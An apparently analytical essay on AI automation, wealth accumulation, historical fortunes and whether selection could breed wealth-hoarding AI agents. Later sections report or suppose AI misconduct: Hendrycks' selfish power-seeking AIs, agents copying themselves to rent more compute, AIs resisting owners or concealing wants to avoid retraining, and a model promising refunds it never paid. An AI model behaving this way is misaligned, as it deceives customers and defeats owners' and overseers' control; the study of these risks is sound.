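In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI capital lowers labour's share whenever the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1, but it lowers wages only when the elasticity is above a second, higher threshold. In the main calibration, the elasticity lies between 1 and that threshold, so wages rise while labour's share falls. Increasing AI capital by 10% reduces labour's share by about 1%, or roughly 0.6 percentage points if the share starts at 60%.

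Trammell points out that Italians are richer than they would be if they were the only people on Earth, because they can trade with the rest of the world, which earns far more than Italy does. People could gain from trading with robots in the same way, unless the robots were better at everything by the same proportion. A worker whom a robot could replace exactly could still charge as much as the robot cost to rent, though that might not be much if robots were very cheap.

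Wages could nevertheless fall. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income near full automation depends on whether augmentation, which makes people more productive at their remaining tasks, outweighs displacement, which leaves them fewer tasks. If the number of human tasks falls by 90%, people have to become ten times as valuable in the rest to keep their income level. Patel added that firms might not want human workers even if they were cheap. If a production line were designed for AIs that think thousands of times faster than people, it could lose more by waiting for a person than it saved on wages.

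People with savings would have some protection. Trammell expects that in a highly automated economy even a small amount of capital would soon buy a lot of machine-made goods. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, according to Trammell and Patel. For the poorest half, homes make up about half of what they own, and a cheap house is of little use for building or running robots. These people also couldn't count on accumulators' saving to raise their wages, as it did in the earlier models, because those models assumed that production needs workers.

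### Counting machines that own themselves

Labour's share of income could also become a misleading guide to who controls the economy. Trammell's puzzle about how to count a self-owning probe in gross domestic product (GDP) applies here too. The earnings of a company's robot count as capital income, but those of a machine that owns itself are harder to classify. Statisticians don't treat parents' work in raising a child as investment, and they might treat a machine's work in copying itself the same way.

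Suppose humans produce $100 trillion of goods and services a year and receive $60 trillion of that in wages, while self-owning machines in space make copies of themselves that would sell for $900 trillion.

| How statisticians treat the machines | GDP | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| They leave them out | $100 trillion | 60% |
| They count them as capital | $1,000 trillion | 6% |
| They count them as workers | $1,000 trillion | 96% |

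Human lives are the same in all three rows. In the first, the economy looks much as it does today, although machines control most of the world's resources. In the last, labour appears to receive almost all income, but most of the workers aren't human. Identifying who dominated such an economy would require knowing who controlled its land, energy and machines.

### When land, energy and matter run short

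Robots that build robots still need metal, power and land. If the world could supply 10,000 times as much energy as it uses today, an economy that doubled its energy use every 25 years would reach that limit in about 330 years, and one that doubled it every year would reach it in about 13 years. Robots that multiplied a hundredfold each year, using energy in proportion, would reach it two years after they came to account for most of the world's energy use. A 10,000% annual return, measured in robots, could therefore last only briefly, unless each robot needed much less energy than the one before or the robots found more resources in space.

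Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources now account for only about 5% of global income, so the poorest countries would gain little even if they owned all of them. Pasture in Montana is cheap enough that the price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources' share of income to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually cover the world, though this could take a long time.

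As resources became the bottleneck, Imas's prediction about returns would partly come true. Another robot would be worth little without the power to run it, so the return on building robots would fall. The income would go to whoever owned the land and energy, and accumulators could outbid others for both. If a plot earns $5,000 a year, an investor who requires a 5% return will pay up to $100,000 for it, while one who accepts 1% will pay up to $500,000. The impatient owner would sell and gradually spend the money, and the accumulator would keep the land.

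People without land or savings would then be worse off than workers in the toy economy, where the accumulator's machines didn't use anything the other 99 people needed. On a crowded planet, a data centre and a farm might need the same land, water and electricity. If wages doubled but competition from machines tripled the price of food, a worker's pay would buy a third less food.

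## If some people never stop accumulating, why do they not already own everything?

If a family had owned a millionth of the world's wealth in 1335, and its wealth had since grown 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, it would own about half of the world's wealth today. No family has come close. Either hardly anyone saves that persistently, or something keeps breaking up the fortunes of those who do.

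In the June conversation with Patel, Trammell said that people who always want more wealth exist today and existed in the past, but that their fortunes didn't last because their children squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Imas thought such people were rare in the first place.

### How much do the rich save?

Economists long disagreed about whether the rich save a larger share of their income than other people. Milton Friedman argued in 1957 that many of the high earners in any given year are having an unusually good year. These people save a larger share than usual because they expect to earn less later. A survey will therefore show high earners saving a larger share of their income, even if people who are rich all their lives save the same share as everyone else.

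Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, tested this with three American surveys. The survey with the best coverage of the very rich followed 728 working-age households through most of the 1980s. Dynan and her co-authors counted any rise in a household's wealth as saving, including increases in the price of things it already owned. For households headed by someone in their forties, they estimated these rates:

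| Position by income | Typical (median) share of income saved |
|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 1% |
| Middle fifth | 11% |
| Richest fifth | 24% |
| Richest 5% | 37% |
| Richest 1% | 51% |

To deal with Friedman's objection, they also estimated each household's long-run income from the value of its cars, which changes less from year to year than income does. The saving rate still rose from 3% in the bottom fifth to 29% in the top fifth. The estimate for the richest 1% fell to 36%, but with a margin of error of about 30 percentage points.

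These results support the view that the rich save more. But even a household that saves half its income is far from being an accumulator.

Norway taxes wealth as well as income, so banks, employers and fund managers report what almost everyone owns and earns. *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (Fagereng, Holm and colleagues, 2021) uses these records for 2005 to 2015 to separate the money that households set aside from capital gains, which are increases in the price of assets they already own.

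Fagereng and his co-authors found that households with positive wealth saved about 7% of their income, almost regardless of how rich they were. When they counted capital gains as both saving and income, the rate rose with wealth, to about 50% for the richest 1%.

Suppose two people each have an income of $100,000 and set aside $10,000. One has no assets, while the other owns $1 million of assets that rise in price by 2%. If the second person doesn't sell any, she has saved $30,000 out of a total income of $120,000, or 25%, without being any thriftier than the first. Fagereng and colleagues, who give this example, call it "saving by holding".

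How this affects the selection argument depends on why prices rose. Suppose a founder's company earns $100 million, pays her a dividend of $20 million and spends the rest on new machines, which raises the value of her shares by $80 million. She spends $18 million of the dividend. She saved 10% of her income on the narrow measure and 82% on the broad one. The broad measure is a better description because her shares rose in value as a result of the company adding machines.

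Share prices can also rise because investors have become willing to accept lower returns. The founder then owns the same machines and receives the same dividends. She is richer on paper but can't afford to spend more every year, so she doesn't need an unusual love of wealth to keep her shares. Fagereng and his co-authors think this is the best explanation for what they found in Norway. But they had to leave goodwill, such as the worth of a brand, out of their valuations of private companies. Their data are therefore least reliable for founders, who matter most to this question.

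Norwegian household wealth rose from about four times annual income in 1995 to seven times in 2015. Fagereng and his co-authors calculate that without capital gains, the ratio would have stayed at about four. They also calculate that if rich and poor had set aside the same share of their income, the ratio would have followed almost the same path as it actually did.

The pattern may be different in the United States. *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compares people's wealth in 2022 with their lifetime earnings. The ratio of wealth to earnings was unusually high only among the top tenth or fifth of earners. Leaving out gains on assets people hadn't yet sold narrowed the difference but didn't remove it.

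*The distribution of capital gains in the United States* (Campbell, Robbins and Wylde, 2025) found that the richest 1% receive 45% of capital gains. Owners sell so little that they pay an effective tax rate of about 5% on these gains.

### What are they saving for?

The rich may save because they are patient and plan to spend the money later. *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (Carroll, 2000) tested this explanation by simulating people who save for retirement and emergencies. Even with a discount rate of zero, the simulated people accumulated far less wealth, relative to their incomes, than the richest 1% of Americans had.

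People who plan to spend everything on themselves should also run down their wealth in old age. Carroll found no clear decline in the wealth of the richest 1% after age 65. They also bought few annuities, which pay an income until death and so let people spend their savings without the risk of running out. Home equity and annuities, including state pensions, made up about 55% of the average over-65 household's wealth, but only 10% for the richest 1%.

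The rich do not seem to save mainly for their children. When a 1992 survey asked people for their five main reasons for saving, only 4% of the richest 1% mentioned leaving an inheritance. Eight wealthy people who discussed saving for three hours in a focus group never mentioned it. If providing for children were the main motive, wealthy elderly people without children should be more likely to spend more than their income. But 23% of those with children had done so in the past year, compared with none of those without.

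This evidence has obvious weaknesses. The surveys included very few childless wealthy people, and some of the parents' spending may have been gifts to their children. People may also not know or admit why they save. Dynan and colleagues regard bequests as one of the better explanations of why saving rises with income, along with uncertainty about future earnings and medical bills. Those risks could easily worry a family with $1 million, but they can hardly explain why a billionaire keeps saving.

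Carroll concludes that the simplest explanation for why the very rich save so much is that they either value wealth as an end in itself or get something from unspent wealth, such as power or status. In his basic model, people below a certain level of wealth spend everything before they die. His formula implies that someone with 10 times that amount leaves 71% of their wealth unspent at death, rising to 90% at 100 times and 99% at 10,000 times.

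Even a weak love of wealth can keep a rich person accumulating. Carroll used the example of Bill Gates, whose fortune was then about $40 billion. At a 10% return, Gates would have had to spend more than $10 million a day just to stop getting richer. Buying paintings, houses or a sports team wouldn't have helped much, because those are also forms of wealth. Once spending another dollar is worth almost nothing to someone, even a mild pleasure in owning things is enough reason to save it instead.

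But Carroll also explains that we can't tell from saving data what kind of pleasure people get from wealth, because people with different motives would save in much the same way. The oil tycoon H. L. Hunt called money "just a way of keeping score". Cornelius Vanderbilt said that giving away surplus money meant giving away control. Other rich people want to outrank their peers or endow a university.

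A desire for control is especially hard to distinguish from a love of wealth when most of a person's fortune is in one company. A founder who sells shares to pay for a more lavish life also gives up votes. She may keep the shares because she wants to run the company, and grow richer as a side effect. If she could keep control without owning the shares, she might be happy to give them away.

Patel's main examples were living founders. Besides Zuckerberg, he mentioned Elon Musk, by far the richest person in the world, who talks about building mass drivers on the Moon to launch cargo into space. Imas's counterexamples were past industrialists, who sought admiration and built libraries.

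Andrew Carnegie fit Patel's account in middle age and Imas's by the time he died. According to a historian whom Carroll quotes, Carnegie promised himself that he would retire once he reached a certain level of wealth, but kept going. He later gave away more than 90% of his fortune. Gates has followed a similar path, announcing in 2025 that he would give away virtually all his remaining wealth over twenty years and then close his foundation.

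Living founders therefore show that people can behave like accumulators for decades, but not that they will do so for life. Carnegie's gifts are also weak evidence about people who expect to live much longer than he did, since he had to leave his money to someone.

### How long do great fortunes last?

*Forbes* magazine has listed the 400 richest Americans every year since 1982. The investment writers Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu found that only 34 of the people on the first list were also on the 2014 list.

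Most of the others hadn't been ruined. Some had died, and the wealth needed to make the list had risen from $75 million in 1982 to $1.55 billion in 2014, or by nearly 10% a year. Someone who started with $75 million and earned 7% a year after spending and taxes would have had about $650 million by 2014, too little to stay on the list. This turnover shows that old fortunes fell behind new ones, which is enough to stop the old ones from taking over.

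Trammell and Patel trace many of the new fortunes to small, young companies that take customers from older ones. Much of each year's growth happens in these companies, and a large part of the gain goes to founders and early employees. These people often aren't the heirs of earlier fortunes, so their success reduces inherited wealth's share of the total. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to end if AIs replace human entrepreneurs, because investors could then own the AI entrepreneurs and leave them to their children.

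Old families are also much less rich than they could have been. Elm Wealth's *The Missing Billionaires* describes a puzzle from the book of the same name by the investors Victor Haghani and James White. If the richest families of a century ago had invested in the stock market, paid their taxes and spent a reasonable fraction of their wealth, they would have tens of thousands of billionaire heirs today. Haghani and White couldn't find even one such heir on the current lists of the rich.

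A newspaper column about the book, TXK Today's *Where Are All the Billionaires?*, gives some of the assumptions. The 1900 census recorded about 4,000 American millionaires. In the book's example, a family has $5 million in 1900, puts it in American shares, spends 2% a year and has 16 descendant households today. The result depends heavily on how fast the money grows after spending, taxes and fees:

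| Growth per year | Family's wealth after 120 years | Wealth of each of 16 households |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $16.8 billion | $1.05 billion |
| 6% | $5.4 billion | $340 million |
| 5% | $1.7 billion | $109 million |
| 3% | $174 million | $11 million |

If the family spends 2% of its fortune a year, the fortune grows at 7% and the heirs end up billionaires. Spending 4% instead cuts growth to 5% and makes the final fortune nine-tenths smaller, even if no heir gambles away the estate.

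The number of missing billionaires also depends on how rich the 4,000 millionaires were. A family that started with $1 million would have only about $210 million per household today, even at 7% growth. But the general point holds, because thousands of families should still be extremely rich.

Haghani and White mainly blame badly judged risks. They argue that many families chose good investments but put the wrong amount of money into them. The bettor who staked 40% of her wealth each round made the same kind of mistake. Haghani and White also argue that the families' spending made the damage worse. Suppose a family has $100 million and spends $5 million a year. If a crash halves its wealth and it doesn't cut back, it is then spending 10% of its wealth a year, and its fortune may never recover.

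In an extreme case, Robert Morris, reputedly the richest American at the time of the Revolution, borrowed heavily to buy land, couldn't repay his creditors and went to debtors' prison. Carroll reports that apparently nobody on the 1995 Forbes list traced their wealth to him. But the list included at least 11 households with descendants of Pierre du Pont, who died in 1817. So family wealth can last well over 150 years, even when the family has many branches.

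Patel suspects that heirs are usually worse at managing capital than the people who made it, and that their wealth often grows more slowly than the economy. This would be unsurprising even if talent ran in families, because people who make great fortunes have exceptional judgement or luck, and their heirs are not selected for either.

### Why was it so hard to own a piece of everything?

An heir with no talent for investing could buy a small piece of every company. Patel argued that if John D. Rockefeller's descendants had done this, they would now be trillionaires. That is roughly the right scale, since Rockefeller's fortune in 1913 was an estimated $900 million, or 2.3% of a year's American output. The same share of output today would be about $700 billion.

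Until the 1970s there were no index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list and charge small investors little. Choosing a few companies instead was risky, because a small fraction of the economy of a century ago accounts for most of the value created since.

If four of 100 equally valuable companies grow a thousandfold over the next century and the rest don't grow at all, someone who owns an equal share of all 100 ends up with about 41 times as much money as they started with. Someone who picks ten at random has a 65% chance of missing all four and making nothing.

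Fees were another obstacle. *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality* (Best and Dogra, 2023) reports that American share funds charged more than 2% of assets a year in 1980 and about 1% in 2007. An extra percentage point a year would have cost the family in the 1900 example about two-thirds of its final fortune. According to Haghani and White's *The missing billionaires*, individual investors also often take too much or too little risk at the wrong time.

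Patel thinks the period when indexing was easy may already be over, because so much of the value of AI is going to private companies. Trammell is less worried, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic may soon sell shares to the public.

Investing in index funds would keep a fortune from falling behind the market. Its owners would still have to reinvest more of their dividends than other shareholders do, or earn a higher return, to increase their share of all wealth.

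Large investors have more reason to seek higher returns. Best and Dogra give the example of someone who can earn an extra 5 percentage points by researching investments full time. That is worth $50 million a year on $1 billion but only $500 on $10,000, so someone with $10,000 would do better to get a job.

Evidence is mixed on whether the rich earn higher returns for the same risk. In Norway, richer households earn higher returns even on the same kinds of assets. In Sweden, most of their advantage seems to come from taking more risk. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. Endowments have an advantage over families because they aren't divided among heirs when someone dies.

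In Best and Dogra's model, cheaper and better investment services eventually leave capital in fewer hands. In the long run, only people who manage their money full time own capital, because everyone else earns too little on their savings to keep them. Better services raise the minimum fortune that makes full-time management worthwhile. Suppose someone has a full-time job that pays $50,000. If managing their money full time would add 5 percentage points to its return, they need $1 million to make quitting worthwhile. If ordinary funds improve so much that full-time management adds only half a point, they need $10 million.

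This result depends on the rich keeping some advantage, however small. If everyone could earn exactly the same return, equally patient households would keep whatever share they started with. AI advisers that gave small savers exactly the same returns as the rich could therefore have a very different effect from advisers that were almost as good.

### Fortunes that nobody was allowed to spend

Some owners have tried to stop their heirs from spending the money. The medieval church came closest to doing this on a national scale. In England, people gave land to monasteries and bishoprics, which outlived any individual and generally couldn't sell it. If the church had received just 0.2% of everyone else's land each year and kept all of it, it would have owned about a third of the country after 200 years.

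Kings and lords objected to the church acquiring land because they collected payments when a landowner died or left a young heir, and the church never did either. Edward I's Statute of Mortmain banned new gifts of land to religious bodies in 1279, but the Crown sold exemptions and lawyers found ways around the ban. The church still held between a fifth and a third of the land in England by the 1530s, according to common estimates. Religious houses then lost their land through confiscation rather than bad investment, when Henry VIII closed about 800 of them and took their property. Much of it soon passed to private buyers.

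Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, tried something similar for his family. He left about £100,000 to his wife and children. The rest, about £600,000 plus some land, was to grow untouched until all the sons and grandsons living at his death had died. Certain male descendants would then inherit everything. According to one calculation, the fund might reach £140 million, and some people feared it would endanger the country.

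Parliament responded with the Accumulations Act of 1800, which generally stopped future wills from letting income build up for more than 21 years after a death. At 5% a year, money nearly triples in that time. The Act came too late to affect Thellusson's own will, which the House of Lords upheld in 1805.

The last grandson died in 1856, and the family went back to court to settle who should inherit. The winners received only a fairly modest fortune because legal costs and poor management had used up much of the money. But the highest forecast, £140 million, was never realistic, since £600,000 growing at 5% would have reached only about £10 million by 1856 and would have needed about 112 years to reach £140 million.

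When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend to young married craftsmen at 5% interest. He expected each fund to have £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another century, after which its fund would have about £4 million, or $18 million at the exchange rate of his day.

After the first century, Boston's fund had about $390,000, while Franklin had expected roughly $580,000. It had grown about 4.6% a year instead of 5%. Philadelphia's fund had well under half as much as Boston's. When the trusts ended in 1990, Boston's fund held nearly $5 million and Philadelphia's a little over $2 million.

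Franklin succeeded in keeping heirs and city officials from spending either fund for 200 years. The main problem was his instructions. As factories gradually replaced apprenticeships, fewer borrowers met his conditions, and some who did borrow failed to repay. Boston did better partly because it moved much of its money into an insurance company that invested it.

In the twentieth century Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, put a few million dollars into trusts meant to last 500 or 1,000 years. Most of the money would eventually go to the state of Pennsylvania, which he hoped could then abolish taxes. At 4% a year, $3 million would grow to nearly $1,000 trillion in 500 years, more than all the household wealth in the world today.

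The trusts never grew like that, because in the 1970s Pennsylvania courts ruled that it was unreasonable to let the income build up for so long. The trustees had to pay the income to a Unitarian religious organisation, which Holdeen had chosen to receive a small part of it while the rest accumulated.

### What could keep a fortune together?

Trammell and Patel suggest that the shocks that once broke up fortunes could disappear if AI made the world more stable, gave people more control over what their descendants did with their wealth, or let owners live indefinitely. Each obstacle calls for a different remedy:

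| What broke up the fortune | Longer lives | AI trustees | Better investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death and heirs | Would remove most of it | Would help | Little effect |
| Foundations that spend | Would delay the spending | Would help only if the founder wanted to keep the money | Little effect |
| Poor investment | Little effect | Would help | Would remove most of it |
| Fees and litigation | Would mean fewer disputes over wills | Would lower fees | Would lower fees |
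| Law | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Longer lives would add most to the fortunes of founders who never lose their desire to accumulate. Michau and colleagues assumed that a family keeps its love of wealth for three generations on average, but Carnegie and Gates both turned to philanthropy within their own lifetimes. A longer life also allows more time for a ruinous mistake. An investor with a 0.5% chance of ruin each year has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it for 200 years.

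AI trustees, if the law allowed them, could be more reliable than heirs, but reliability isn't always enough to keep a fortune growing. An obedient trustee would have kept looking for young married craftsmen to lend Franklin's money to long after most of them had gone to work in factories. A trustee allowed to change the instructions could have earned more, but could also have drifted away from what Franklin wanted. And an obedient trustee working for Carnegie would have given his fortune away, because that was what he wanted.

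Better investing is the most certain of these improvements, because much of it has already happened. Anyone can now buy a cheap index fund, and a family that bought one would avoid the mistakes that Haghani and White describe. The family would still have to limit its spending for several generations.

None of these changes would protect a fortune from the law. Parliament acted against plans like Thellusson's within three years of his death, when the money had barely begun to grow, because it was frightened by forecasts of the fortune's eventual size. The Pennsylvania courts also intervened centuries before Holdeen's trusts could have become a threat.

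But lawmakers have since relaxed many of these rules. South Dakota and several other American states let family trusts last forever. In 2009 Parliament removed the limit on accumulating income for most new non-charitable trusts in England and Wales, and let them last for up to 125 years. Over that time, money earning 5% a year would grow about 450-fold.

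## Would AI systems come to want wealth for its own sake?

An AI trustee that followed its founder's instructions for centuries would be better at accumulating wealth than most heirs, even if it wanted nothing for itself. Patel's selection argument doesn't depend on such instructions. He expects the AIs that grow fastest to become the most common, whatever their makers intended.

Suppose two copies of an AI agent do paid work online. Each earns $110 a month for every $100 it spends on computing power. The first pays its profit to its owner and stays the same size. The second uses its profit to rent more computers and run more copies of itself. If there is enough work for all the copies, the second agent will be about ten times as large after two years and about 300 times as large after five. It would grow this much even if it reinvested its profit only because a software bug stopped it from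 paying its owner.

Patel thinks selection could also act on firms that use AIs. If two firms earn 10% a year on their capital, and one reinvests 40% of its profit while the other reinvests 90%, the first will be 7 times its original size after 50 years and the second 74 times. But shareholders who receive dividends can invest them in other firms, so the owners of the smaller firm needn't be poorer. A firm that keeps expanding after it runs out of good projects will also earn less than its rivals, and its shareholders may replace whoever runs it.

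In an article from the Darden School of Business, the economist Anton Korinek describes companies such as Google and Facebook as already being artificially intelligent agents. They accumulate wealth and use more and more resources to maintain and improve themselves. But people own these companies and can do something else with the money.

### Evolution among twenty agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) showed that selection can change how AI agents behave even when none of them is trying to make money. Each simulated market had 20 agents, which all used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but had slightly different written instructions.

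Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer to an arithmetic problem. In one kind of market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, mistakes were free, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with instructions reworded from those of one of the five most profitable agents. For comparison, a third group had no payments, and a program replaced two agents at random each round.

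| | Accuracy, round 1 to round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No payments | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The changes in the third group could have been due to chance. No agent knew the payment rules or received any feedback. Even so, in eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single original agent.

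This supports Patel's claim that nobody has to design the agents that prevail. But the experiment didn't select for saving, because a rich agent couldn't use its money to make more copies of itself. The experimenters gave each new agent 1,000 units. In the market that charged for tokens, the average agent was still losing 60 units a round at the end.

### What selection for saving would need

Selection would favour AIs that save only if AIs differed in how much they saved, controlled what they earned, and kept the same saving habits through copying and retraining.

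Owners can easily make their AI agents save at different rates, since one can tell an agent to reinvest everything and another can ask for a monthly payment. But the models' own preferences may be becoming more alike. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that more capable language models had more similar preferences, and suggested that this was because their training data overlaps. If equally patient models managed everyone's money, none would gain on the others by saving.

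A bigger obstacle is that AI systems don't control what they earn. When a language model drafts a contract, the customer pays the developer and the model keeps nothing. The developer then runs more copies of whichever models customers will pay for, so models spread by being useful rather than by saving. A developer that spends its profits on chips may end up running many more copies, but the developer does the saving. An AI could save for itself only if it held property, legally or otherwise.

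Software can be copied exactly, so an AI's habits pass to its copies more reliably than a family's habits pass to its heirs. But developers replace their models frequently. If a firm adopts a new model every year, and each new model has a 90% chance of keeping the old one's habit of saving, the habit has only about a 0.5% chance of lasting 50 years.

Written instructions could last much longer, because a firm can give the same ones to every new model. Developers already select among versions of the parts of an agent outside the model. *DarwinX* (2026), by researchers at Salesforce, describes a system that tests changes to the software around a coding agent and keeps the versions that perform best, without changing the model. A firm could select its investment agents the same way, based on profit.

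### Does natural selection favour selfish AIs?

Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, makes the best-known version of the evolutionary argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection occurs when individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AIs will meet all three conditions.

Hendrycks expects competition to push companies into letting AIs handle company money, manage other AIs and decide whom to employ. AIs with weaker rules would tend to win. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. He expects the most successful AIs to protect themselves and seek power and resources.

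By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps an AI's own design spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. So even if he is right, AIs might behave like accumulators without valuing wealth for its own sake.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that Hendrycks overlooks the difference between blind selection and breeding. Wild animals evolved to compete for resources, but people bred many kinds of dog to be gentle and obedient. As long as humans decide which AIs to develop, copy and release, they can select for obedience too. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that this makes AI safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs.

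Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition doesn't have to make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish airlines that have accidents. They accept that AI is harder to understand than an aircraft and has many more uses. They agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AIs "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without supervision and compete for money and computing time. The agent that rented computers to run more copies of itself would be an example.

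*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AIs the opposite of selfish, and that the real danger is flattery. This is too reassuring. A rich customer might find an investment agent useful precisely because it never stops accumulating wealth. Selection for usefulness would then produce an AI that keeps accumulating, even though it is loyal to its customer.

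The remaining dispute is partly about how close AIs are to evolving outside human control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that uncertainty is no reason to delay precautions when the damage could be irreversible. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test for when a group of AI agents has become able to evolve. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), humans will decide which AIs get computing power "at least initially". That control could weaken as AIs do more to design their successors.

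*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a case in which helping humans slows an AI's growth, but humans can rescue the AIs they like after a failure. Suppose selfish AIs grow by 20% in a normal year and helpful ones by 10%. One year in ten, a failure wipes out 90% of the selfish AIs, while people repair enough of the helpful ones to limit their loss to 20%. In the long run, the helpful AIs grow by about 7% a year and the selfish ones shrink by about 6%.

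If people can't tell selfish AIs from helpful ones, and so repair both, the selfish AIs grow by about 15% a year and outgrow the helpful ones. The paper's model has a similar threshold, beyond which humans direct their help too inaccurately for selection to favour any helpfulness. Breeding AIs for good behaviour therefore works only if people can recognise it.

### Three reasons an AI might accumulate

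An AI might accumulate money because someone told it to, because it needs the money for another goal, or because it values wealth for its own sake. For example, three AIs might each manage $1 billion. The first is following a bank's instruction to make as much money as possible. The second is saving for computing power to prove mathematical theorems. The third just wants to have the money.

| | The owner says to give the money away | Someone offers all the proofs it could want for the money |
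|---|---|---|
| Told to make money | Gives it away | Asks the owner |
| Wants proofs | Resists | Accepts |
| Wants wealth itself | Resists | Refuses |

These are the responses of AIs that don't hide what they want. An AI that expected its developer to retrain it for disobedience might give the money away even if it wanted to keep it.

Many writers on AI expect advanced systems to be instrumental accumulators like the second AI, since money and computing power are useful for almost any goal. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry objects that this argument "rests on contested assumptions" about how thinking and motivation are connected. Even if the argument is right, it gives no reason to expect an AI like the third.

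An AI like the third could arise by accident during training. If every task rewarded an AI for ending up with more money, it might come to want the money itself, much as Mill thought people do. Pilgrim and colleagues found a similar side effect in a market that charged agents for tokens and paid the same for right and wrong answers. The market didn't reward mistakes directly, but accuracy collapsed because agents that saved money by writing less also made more mistakes. Developers who select AIs for profit might likewise end up with AIs that are reluctant to part with money, though this is only a possibility.

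### What do language models say they want?

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, then gave each outcome the score that best explained the model's choices. Larger models were more consistent. The largest preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the cases tested.

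The researchers then rated how much power each outcome would give an AI. Models of all sizes had a moderate tendency to prefer outcomes that gave them power without coercion. Larger models disliked coercive power, with some exceptions. This is some evidence that models favour outcomes an accumulator would favour, but it can't show whether they want power as a means or as an end.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to that question. It used 20 short scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. One start might have a 70% chance of leading to the good ending and the other a 20% chance. Larger models tended to value each start according to where it was likely to lead, as an agent does with something it wants as a means. A similar experiment could test whether an AI values wealth for its own sake by describing fortunes it could never use and asking whether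 it prefers the larger one.

The main weakness of all these results is that the models gave nothing up for the options they chose. A model's stated preference for more money may come from training on human writing, since people usually prefer more money. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time, but this still only compares the models' statements with each other.

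### Are language models patient?

Mazeika and colleagues also offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely fit hyperbolic discounting, a pattern common in humans in which a short delay sharply reduces how much a reward is valued, but each further month reduces it less. The researchers concluded that such models give considerable weight to the future.

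An agent that discounts this way could still be bad at accumulating wealth. Suppose it treats $1,000 in a month's time as worth $909 today, and $1,000 in five years' time as worth $143. Today, it values money arriving in month 60 only 1.4% less than money arriving in month 59, so if investments earn 3% a month, it plans to save during that month. But when month 59 arrives, the agent wants a 10% return for waiting a month, so it spends the money instead. Unless it can commit itself in advance, it will keep planning to save and then spending the money when the time comes.

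The pattern is also less reliable than GPT-4o's answers suggest. Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose answers were too inconsistent. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested models with later payments of about $25 to $85, and most didn't become more likely to wait as the reward for waiting improved.

Models may also be imitating people. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model explained one of its answers by writing that it had no use for money and had estimated a discount rate typical of humans. Such explanations aren't always accurate, but this one would account for the resemblance to human discounting. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) offers a way to check, by combining choices of this kind with direct changes to a model's internal activity.

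*EconEvals* (2025) had models choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger amount one month to five years later. The researchers worked out the interest rate that best matched each model's choices, and also tested whether models could follow a rate the user had specified. The results can show how patient an AI would be with someone else's money, which matters if people let AIs manage their savings, but not whether the AI wants money for itself.

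### AIs that run businesses

Business trials test what AIs do as well as what they say. In Project Vend, a 2025 trial by Anthropic and the company Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. It let customers talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes below cost, and lost about a fifth of its original $1,000. In a later phase, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money.

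Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench. In its second version, a model starts with $500, operates a vending machine for a simulated year, and is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its final bank balance. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with an average of about $8,000 and had promised refunds it never paid.

These trials show how well an AI makes money when told to, and what rules it will break while doing so, but not what it would do with money if nobody had told it to make a profit. The first shopkeeper's generosity is weak evidence that it had no strong desire for money, but it might just have been bad at business.

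A better test would be to give an AI a fund, let it decide how much to spend on its own projects, and then tell it that it will lose all the money in the fund in ten years. As in the earlier example, an AI that was merely patient would start spending much faster than one that loved wealth. An AI trying to maximise its final balance would spend nothing. The test would work only if the AI believed the announcement and had projects it wanted to spend money on.

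### Choosing an AI's patience and appetite for risk

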